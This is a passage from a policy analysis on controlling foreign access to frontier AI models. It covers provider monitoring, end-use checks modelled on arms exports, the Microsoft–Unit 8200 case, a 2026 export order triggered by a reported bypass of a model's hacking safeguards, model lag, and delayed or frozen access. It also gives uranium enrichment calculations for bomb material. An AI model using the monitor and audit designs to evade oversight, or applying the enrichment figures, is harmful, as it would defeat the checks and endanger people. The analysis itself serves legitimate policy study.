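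Anthropic might have struggled to make that distinction from the requests alone. A script that trains a language model uses many of the same software libraries as one that trains a bank's fraud detector, and repairing the network between AI chips is similar to repairing the network in any other data centre. A request for code to coordinate 10,000 chips is more revealing, but an engineer can ask for code for eight chips and then change the settings.

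CNAS groups the evidence available to providers into four kinds: the content of prompts, the customer's identity, the origin of the traffic and the customer's behaviour over time. Unlike a distiller, a research team sends varied requests, much like any software company, so the provider has to rely more on identity and content. If the customer uses a cloud platform, the model's developer may not see the content. Amazon, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts.

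Blocking requests by subject also has limits. Fable 5's classifiers divert some requests about building cutting-edge AI to the weaker Opus 4.8, but Opus can still write training code. If the weaker model worked half as fast on the same tasks, the recipient would lose little, as the table shows. To slow the recipient much, the restriction would have to keep AI out of whole parts of the research. Refusing all machine learning code would do that, but it would also stop hospitals, banks and universities from building the harmless models that a bargain is meant to encourage.

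Secretly giving worse code to customers suspected of doing AI research would be more dangerous than giving less informative answers to those suspected of distillation, because a provider that misjudged a customer could introduce faults into a hospital's software.

### Research help under verified training limits

Blocking help with AI research may seem unnecessary if inspectors can verify how much a recipient trains, because better code is of little use without chips to run it on. Tadepalli's analysis supports both this argument and regulations that restrict research compute. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays fixed, and ten times as fast only if compute also grows tenfold.

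But a limit on the size of a training run does not limit total research compute. A thousand experiments of 10²¹ operations, each far below Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴, together use as much compute as one run at that limit. An agreement would have to cap the recipient's total research compute, so inspectors would need to distinguish small experiments from permitted work on the same chips.

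Better methods also make a fixed compute limit less restrictive. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a recipient limited to 10²⁴ operations could match DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴, after one year. If research help doubled the pace of improvement, the recipient would need six months. The real gain could be smaller because some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger runs than in small ones, according to Epoch AI.

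Some improvements may not require a new training run. In one experiment, M2.7 analysed failures, changed code and tested the result over more than 100 rounds, raising a model's coding performance by 30 percent on MiniMax's internal tests. An inspector who counted training operations could miss such gains.

The recipient could also prepare for a much larger run while the limit held. Its engineers could use the provider's model to write and test the software, then start the run soon after the recipient left the agreement.

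Scher and colleagues supported permitting inference partly because they judged that models could not yet substantially advance AI research. That judgement now looks out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. By Scher and colleagues' argument, an agreement signed today would have to cover inference too, but many governments would refuse to let anyone read their engineers' requests.

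## Use restrictions and end-use checks on foreign governments

More than 100 governments have accepted American weapons or military services on terms that let American officials check what happens to them. These end-use checks are the closest existing model for limiting how a foreign government uses an AI service, though many governments would object to a foreign company reading their requests to an AI model.

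### How the United States checks on exported weapons

Control starts with a promise. In a sale between governments, the buyer signs a letter in which it agrees to use the weapons only for authorised purposes, keep them secure and not pass them on without American consent. If the agreement names no purposes, US law supplies a list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence, as GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

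The State Department's Blue Lantern programme can check foreign buyers of weapons before the department grants an export licence, before the goods ship or after they arrive. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. It closed more than 350, of which 27 percent ended unfavourably, down from more than a third the year before. Officials choose cases partly by comparing applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so these rates probably overstate how common problems are in arms exports generally. The most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, which occurred in 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

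The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers sales and transfers between governments. Its staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check every quarter, which they usually do while on other business. For the most sensitive weapons, they inspect the storage site once a year and count the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Another inventory showed that some night-vision devices were missing.

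If a government substantially violates the terms it agreed to, US law bars further sales and deliveries until the President determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it won't recur. Exporters can be fined. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025 across all the exports it controls, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

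### Where the arms checks fall short

End-use checks are much better at showing where a weapon is than how its owner uses it. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. Inspectors can check serial numbers to see whether a missile is still in its bunker, but they can't learn from this what the missiles already fired were aimed at.

By February 2025 the Defense Department had recorded 158 possible violations of all kinds. The Defense or State Department learned of 12 from news reports and social media, and the foreign partners reported 15. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had decided whether the other incidents needed reporting. The official responsible for one open case, the alleged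 transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, did not remember it.

Punishing a partner is also awkward. GAO examined 12 incidents in detail and found American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. A Defense Department official said embassy staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices because doing so could disrupt relations with the host country. An AI leader would face the same temptation to overlook violations by a partner it needed for other reasons.

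More money and staff can improve monitoring. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews faulted the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. In a separate audit, GAO found that staffing gaps and limited training hampered the Commerce Department's monitoring of exported firearms.

### The equivalents for an AI service

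Each stage of arms control has a rough counterpart for a model that the provider hosts.

| Arms export | AI service | Main weakness when the customer is a government |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's written promise | Contract terms and usage policy | Broad terms are hard to enforce, and strict ones hard to sell |
| Check on the buyer before the licence | Verified agencies and named users | One login can serve a whole office or an automated system |
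| Inventory by serial number | Logs of accounts, times and volumes | They show how much the customer uses, but not what for |
| Visit to the site | Automated classifiers and audits of requests | Someone, or some software, has to read the requests |
| Halt to further sales | Suspension | The customer keeps its saved answers and may have another supplier |

The provider can suspend a service within minutes, whereas a delivered tank keeps working. But it first has to know that the customer has broken the rules, which depends partly on how clearly the contract states them. In one case GAO describes, an ally may have misused an American aircraft, but the State Department concluded that there was no violation because the letter of sale had not clearly defined the aircraft's purpose. A clause forbidding a ministry to use a model "for weapons" would cause similar arguments, for example over whether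 the ministry could use it to plan deliveries for a munitions factory.

Governments also resist restrictive terms of use. The Pentagon wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A small country would have less bargaining power, but its defence ministry would also object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out.

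Named accounts help a provider set different restrictions for different kinds of work. The provider could give staff at a national cyber defence agency fewer restrictions on hacking questions than staff at a tax office, and tie each login to a physical security key. It could then see from its logs if one official's account suddenly made 50,000 requests in a night, but not whether the requests were for defence or attack.

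### Why checking use means reading secrets

A provider cannot verify what a government does with an AI model unless the provider, or someone it trusts, sees material that the government has good reason to hide. An arms inspector can count missiles without learning the army's plans, but requests to an AI model often contain a government's plans. If an intelligence agency asks for a translation of an intercepted call, the text reveals whose phone the agency is tapping. If a defence agency asks for help with a flaw in its network, the provider can learn from the request how to break in.

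The US government is as protective of its own systems as any other. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that, after ProPublica exposed the practice, a new law barred engineers in China and other adversarial countries from this work. An Indian or Brazilian ministry has less to fear from American engineers than the Pentagon has from Chinese ones, but it would still worry that what they saw could reach Washington. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Partner countries might worry that they would later be classed as adversaries themselves.

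Even a provider that can read every request may not be able to tell what the customer is doing. A transcript of two people discussing groceries looks the same whether the police tapped one phone with a warrant or the army tapped every phone. To tell the difference, the provider would need to know how the customer obtained the recording.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how much a supplier can miss about a government's use of its technology. In 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, and the two organisations then planned to move sensitive intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. From 2022 the unit used Azure to store phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance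 of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's reporting, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a data centre in the Netherlands. People in the unit described their aim as "a million calls an hour". Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit would store.

In May 2025, after press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

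On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on the archive. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The company's president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not opened the stored files. The records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

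So the limit in this part of the case was a promise rather than a technical barrier. Microsoft had records of the ministry's storage and AI use before the Guardian published its story, but found the violation only after outsiders told it what to look for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the investigation never established exactly what was in the files or how the military used them. Intelligence sources had told the Guardian that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes.

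The suspension seems to have done the unit little harm. The unit apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and sources told the Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials told local media they had backed up the data and that operations had not suffered, though they had reason to play down the loss. An AI provider's threat to suspend could be more effective, because storage is easy to replace, while a customer that lost access to a frontier model might find no equal elsewhere.

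Suspending a government's service would also lead other governments to avoid depending on one supplier. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if suspensions become common. Amazon and Google had already agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach.

### Monitors, summaries and auditors

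A provider could place its own monitor inside the ministry to read requests on site and report only whether they broke the agreed rules, so no secret text would leave the building. But the host would probably require the monitor to hold its security clearance, and could then forbid that person to tell the provider anything. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. Microsoft promises in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries.

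Software could read the requests instead. In a privacy-preserving summary, a model sorts them by subject inside a sealed system, and the provider receives only the totals. To keep individual projects secret, the system omits any subject with fewer than, say, 1,000 requests. Such a summary would probably have revealed an operation as large as Unit 8200's, which involved millions of transcribed phone calls, but it would hide a small team that asked 200 questions about attacking a power grid. Lowering the threshold would reveal the team, but would also expose small, legitimate secret projects.

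The software could also block prohibited requests and report nothing. Remote attestation, a signed report of what software a machine is running, could assure the provider that the filter was in place and the government that no text was leaving the machine. This approach suits requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as how to make a pathogen. It does little about surveillance, where the danger depends on context. It also does little about attacks that a user splits into many harmless requests, because a provider can detect those only by keeping records. Anthropic admits that its 30-day retention policy causes real problems with customers.

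A third-party auditor could examine such records without giving them to the provider. The provider and the government might each hold half of the key to an encrypted log, and together unlock a random sample for auditors both had approved. If one request in 10,000 broke the rules, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one violation. At a minute per request, reading the sample would take 500 hours, which a small team could manage every few months. The auditors would still have to recognise a violation, and a government that expected audits could do its forbidden work on a different model.

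An independent auditor can verify little without access to the customer's files. Covington was an outside firm with technical help, but it worked under the same rule as Microsoft and never saw the ministry's files. Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to open theirs to anyone. Under a more realistic agreement, auditors would check the civilian ministries and the provider would exclude secret work from the frontier service, because it could not see any requests made to an air-gapped copy of the model.

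### The order of June 2026

A recipient can also lose access without having broken any rule. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking.

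Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

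Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why separating users by nationality is difficult. Many people reach a model through their employer's software or an automated agent, and the provider may see only the employer's account. To comply, the employer would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work passed through the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had a weaker substitute.

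On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the order for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and fix security risks. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

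The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a hospital or tax office abroad could have done nothing to prevent or shorten it. Under the arms laws, a cut-off is at least supposed to follow a finding about the buyer's conduct. A government that accepted limits on its own AI in return for access would want the agreement to name the grounds for suspension, require notice and provide a way to appeal.

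### Whether remote access is an export

The order also rested on disputed law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology. The regulations also count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". But a person who sends Claude a question receives an answer, while the model stays on the provider's computers.

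Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out two objections. The first is that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The second is that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security held in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and the cloud industry has relied on them for years.

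Lutnick's letter cited the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule on exports that risk ending up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing this, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers. The suit was pending when the order was withdrawn, which may have left the court with little to decide.

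The government's best argument is probably that some of the model's answers are exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that remote access to controlled technology can be an export. If a model gave a foreign user controlled technical information, the department could plausibly treat that answer the same way. This argument would justify controls on particular answers more easily than it would justify the ban on foreign access, which also stopped harmless uses of Fable such as writing poems.

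The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority to control a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item subject to US export rules, if that use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubts about existing law. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

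The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, Caixin Global (2026) reports. The Senate never passed an earlier version. It had not voted on the new one by the end of July and does not appear to have done so since. Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill.

The Commerce Department has already acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Its November rule requires a licence for the chips in data centres that serve certain Chinese companies. The rule covers chips sent abroad, which everyone agrees are exports. It does not cover a foreigner who queries a model running in Virginia, because no chips have left the country. The Remote Access Security Act would only partly fill this gap. It would establish that the bureau can control remote use of a controlled item, but would leave open whether a model,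 as distinct from its weights, is such an item.

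## How much of the benefit small, narrow and older models deliver

Controls on a frontier model would matter less if the leader could share a weaker model that did most of the same work. That might be a small model that runs on cheap hardware, a specialist system built for one kind of job, or a trailing-edge model, which is months or years behind the frontier. How much the recipient loses by using a weaker model depends on which tasks it wants done and how quickly frontier models become able to do new ones.

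### A simple model of benefit

Suppose each task has a value, v, and a minimum capability, c, that a model needs in order to do it. A model's benefit is then the total value of the tasks within its reach:

benefit of a model with capability C = Σ v, summed over every task with c ≤ C

A tax office that only needs its letters summarised gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems, but a drug laboratory may find that a small, narrow or older model can't quite do the task it cares about most.

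Now suppose that the total value AI can deliver grows by a factor g each year, and that the recipient always has the model the leader had L months ago. At any moment it forgoes this share of the value at the frontier:

share forgone = 1 − g^(−L/12)

If the value doubles yearly, a seven-month lag forgoes 1 − 2^(−7/12), or about a third. The loss is much smaller if growth is slow:

| Lag | Value doubles every two years | Value doubles every year | Value quadruples every year |
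|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 7 months | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 14 months | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 24 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |

Nobody has measured this growth rate, and capability itself has not grown steadily. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmark results on one scale, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The formula also counts what AI could do, not what people use it for, so a ministry held back by its own procedures rather than by its model would lose less than the table suggests.

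The loss also depends on how much the missing tasks are worth. If the frontier model can do 100 tasks and the older model can do 90 of them, the recipient loses 10 percent of the value when all the tasks are worth the same. If each of the ten harder tasks the older model can't do is worth ten times as much as an easier one, the loss is 53 percent (100 out of 190). So a small difference in test scores can mean a large difference in benefit. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent. If that meant 3 missing tasks in 100, each worth ten times as much as any of the others, the loss would be 24 percent.

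### How far Chinese and open models trail

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 estimate.

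In Epoch AI's newest scores, which run to August 2026, the top Chinese model is Kimi K3, released on 16 July, with 157.3 points. That falls between the scores of the leading American models in February (156.2) and March (158.6), a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90 percent range for K3's score allows a lag of about three to seven months. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

These figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also estimates how long a follower would need to reach today's frontier. If Moonshot's trend continues, it would draw level with Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model. This projection relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. The second measure is more useful for anyone trying to contain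 a dangerous ability, because it counts from the day the ability first appears.

The choice of tests can change the answer even more. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to tests of AI agents and short coding problems, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

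In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used different tests, some of them not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months. ECI scores support CAISI's estimate, since V4 Pro scored 149.2 and GPT-5, released eight months before it, scored 150.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

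### Small models and specialist systems

A recipient may not need a model near the frontier. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested whether language models could run the ticket machines of six metro systems, including Atlanta's and Beijing's. In each of 955 cases, the model had to look up routes, fares and disruptions and then tell the machine what to display. In one case, a passenger wants to cross San Francisco Bay while the rail tunnel is closed, and the model has to direct them to a free replacement bus.

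Hendriks fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on up to 600 successful examples from larger open models. On 238 cases held back from training, it scored 91.3 on the automatically checked part of the test, compared with 91.4 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 90.0 for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The small model takes up 2.6 gigabytes, so it could run inside a station without a foreign provider.

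The result owes more to the job being easy than to small models being powerful. A program with fixed rules and no language model scored 84.6, and the Qwen model scored about 89.3 before fine-tuning. The language models beat the program mainly on cases that needed a decision, such as a change of policy or several problems at once. The Qwen model did not tie with GPT-5.4 on the combined score, which also covers the quality of the advice.

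The study also shows that a model needs a minimum capability to do the job, after which making it larger helps little. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 15 points higher than the one with 2 billion, but going from 4 to 27 billion added only about three points.

Smaller models are also gaining general ability. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model from April 2026, scored 145.0 on the ECI, slightly above the model that led the index a year earlier. Hendriks ran a model of the same size on a single graphics card. If value doubles yearly, a recipient with that card would get about half the value of a frontier model, from a model that a leader could not switch off.

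Specialist systems separate benefit from danger more cleanly. A weather model produces forecasts from atmospheric measurements, and even someone with its weights can't use it to write an exploit. But a specialist system can be dangerous within its own subject, as a protein model trained on viruses could be. Specialist systems may also lose their advantage to general models, as specialised protein models did to Anthropic's Mythos-class models on one task.

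### What users pay for

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that customers mostly were not switching to lesser models, though we would expect them to if those models delivered most of the benefit. The study covered OpenRouter, an aggregator that handles about 1 percent of spending on AI inference. Closed models processed 80 percent of the tokens there and earned over 95 percent of the revenue.

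Closed models had a modest lead in quality over open ones from May to September 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that open models had 89.6 percent of closed models' performance in that period and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks.

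Customers may pay more because they place a high value on the last tenth of performance. A customer who knowingly pays $1.86 instead of 23 cents must value the difference at $1.63 or more. But this can't explain why people paid extra for models that scored lower. Nagle points to the cost of rebuilding software around a new model and to worries about reliability, regulation and security. He also thinks some customers are mistaken, such as those who fear that using an open model makes their private data public.

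Usage has changed a lot since then. Tunguz (2025), an investor, reported in December that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had settled at 22 to 25 percent after a brief rise to 35. Tunguz (2026) later put the share at 69.1 percent for a single week, counting only traffic that OpenRouter attributes to a named model.

Closed models' remaining 31 percent of the tokens would still account for about three-quarters of the spending if those models still cost six to eight times as much per token. The data also cover only one week, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the best model is good enough. Many customers seem to send routine work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the rest, as they would if each task had its own minimum capability.

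A recipient government has the same reasons as a company to prefer a supported service. An older model that a leader offered with maintenance, security fixes and help in the local language might therefore deliver more benefit than a free download with the same test scores.

### Long tasks and research

Older models fall short most clearly on long pieces of work. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, released a day apart in April 2026, range from a tie to less than half:

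| Test | Type of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering, public test | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, private test | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, mostly private test | 46% | 79% |
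| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Part of the pattern may come from developers tuning their models to public tests. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test multi-step software work, but the gap is 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which is private.

Task length matters too, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it finishes only 22 percent of the time. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, when the leader's model can manage ten-hour tasks, a model seven months older can manage tasks of about three hours.

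A lag that limits hacking also seems to limit much of the most valuable software work. The trailing model scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on hacking but nearly matched it in science, which is good news for a leader. However, it fell almost as far behind on PortBench as on hacking, and PortBench resembles work that companies pay for.

Research is a special case because recipients with older models can still benefit from results that only a frontier model can produce. They can read a proof once someone publishes it, so they may lose little in pure mathematics. A new drug, however, may be patented and expensive. A leader could make up for some of the lag by sharing the results of frontier research, or the proceeds, rather than the model.

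### Delayed access as a safeguard

Under delayed access, the leader shares each model a fixed time after releasing it. This preserves the leader's advantage but only postpones dangers that depend on how capable a model is, regardless of who is ahead. If the leader's best model reaches a dangerous level in January, a recipient on a seven-month delay has the same capability in August.

Such a delay can be short. About three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed one run of UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, had completed six fewer steps on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within days.

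How much a delay helps therefore depends on what defenders can do in that time. A delay of months is useful against software flaws, many of which companies can patch by then, but less useful against a pathogen, because a country might need years to build up vaccines and protective equipment. If the value of AI doubled every year, a two-year delay would leave recipients with a quarter of the benefit, and few governments would accept limits on their own AI in return for that.

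The recipient will also compare the offer with the open models it can download for free. If the value of frontier models doubles every year, an open model four months behind the frontier delivers 79 percent of the newest model's value. A leader's model would deliver 89 percent if shared after two months, but only 67 percent after seven, which is less than the open model. A long delay therefore makes the offer nearly worthless, while the recipient can still get general capability from open models. But a delay can withhold an ability in which open models lag by more than their average, as they seem to in hacking.

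That calculation takes the open models' lag as given, although part of their progress may depend on access to the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capability from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If the followers' progress was mainly homegrown, they would close the gap. If they relied mainly on American models, they would slow down too, and a delay that applied to all customers would also hold back the free open models.

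### Freezing the shared level

A freeze sets a ceiling on capability instead of a waiting period. The leader could freeze only what it shares, giving recipients one approved model and no successors while its own development continued. Or everyone could stop together, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If value would otherwise double yearly, the arrangements look very different after three years:

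| Arrangement | Recipient's benefit, as a share of what an unrestricted frontier would offer | Leader's advantage | When the recipient gets a newly dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month delay | 67% | Seven months | Seven months after the leader |
| Freeze on shared models only | 12.5% | Grows every year | Not from the shared model, but perhaps from another source |
| Freeze on everyone's training | 12.5% | Mostly gone | Not while the freeze holds and methods stand still |

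A freeze that applied only to shared models would probably not last, because open models would overtake the approved one within months and the recipient would then have little reason to keep its side of the agreement. Under a universal freeze, the recipient would lose just as much compared with unrestricted development, but it would not fall further behind anyone. Both figures may be too low, since people would keep finding new uses for a frozen model.

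Capability can keep rising under a limit on computation because training methods improve, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. DeepSeek's models show how quickly it could rise without such restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in total to train R1 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train V3.2, which was released ten months later. V3.2 scored almost seven points higher on the ECI, equal to about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Some of that gain may have come from distilling newer American models, which a universal freeze would prevent.

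A leader could also base access on test results rather than dates. Recipients would get each new model immediately, and so lose nothing, until one exceeded an agreed level of ability in hacking or biology. They would then keep the last model below that level and get no newer ones unless the developer could remove the dangerous ability or defences improved enough to raise the permitted level.

Any freeze also has to cover the developers behind the leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits worldwide, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

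## Sealed technology in uranium enrichment and arms exports

A leader in AI could share its best technology, rather than a weaker model, in a form that the recipient can use but not copy. Suppliers of nuclear and military equipment have tried this for decades through black-box transfers, in which the buyer may operate the equipment but not open, study or copy it. The AI equivalent would be encrypted model weights in a secure enclave on the recipient's premises.

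### Why the same machines make fuel and bombs

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bomb makers generally want about 90 percent.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, so the gas closer to the centre contains a little more uranium-235. The molecules differ in weight by less than 1 percent, so one machine enriches the gas very little. Operators connect thousands of machines in a cascade, in which each stage passes its slightly enriched gas to the next. An operator who wants bomb material can feed reactor fuel back into the machines or connect more stages.

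Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For P kilograms of product, W of waste and F of feed, which contain fractions p, w and f of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln( x / (1 − x) )

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

If the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, the work comes to:

| Uranium-235 in the product | SWU per kilogram of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
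|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 | 67% |
| 20% | 192 | 89% |
| 90% | 214 | 100% |

Making ordinary reactor fuel takes two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material, because the early stages remove most of the uranium-238. Zhang (2015), in *China’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, puts the capacity of one type of Russian centrifuge at about 2.5 separative work units (SWU) a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. To produce that much in a year, a country would need about 2,100 of these centrifuges starting from natural uranium, 700 starting from reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent uranium-235, and 230 starting from fuel enriched to 20 percent.

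### Urenco's machines in France and the United States

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, builds some of the world's best centrifuges. In the early 2000s its French competitor Areva needed to replace an ageing plant that used a different process. Areva chose Urenco's technology because it used less energy, according to a French Senate report. The two companies became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), ETC owns and controls all the classified know-how for designing and making the centrifuges.

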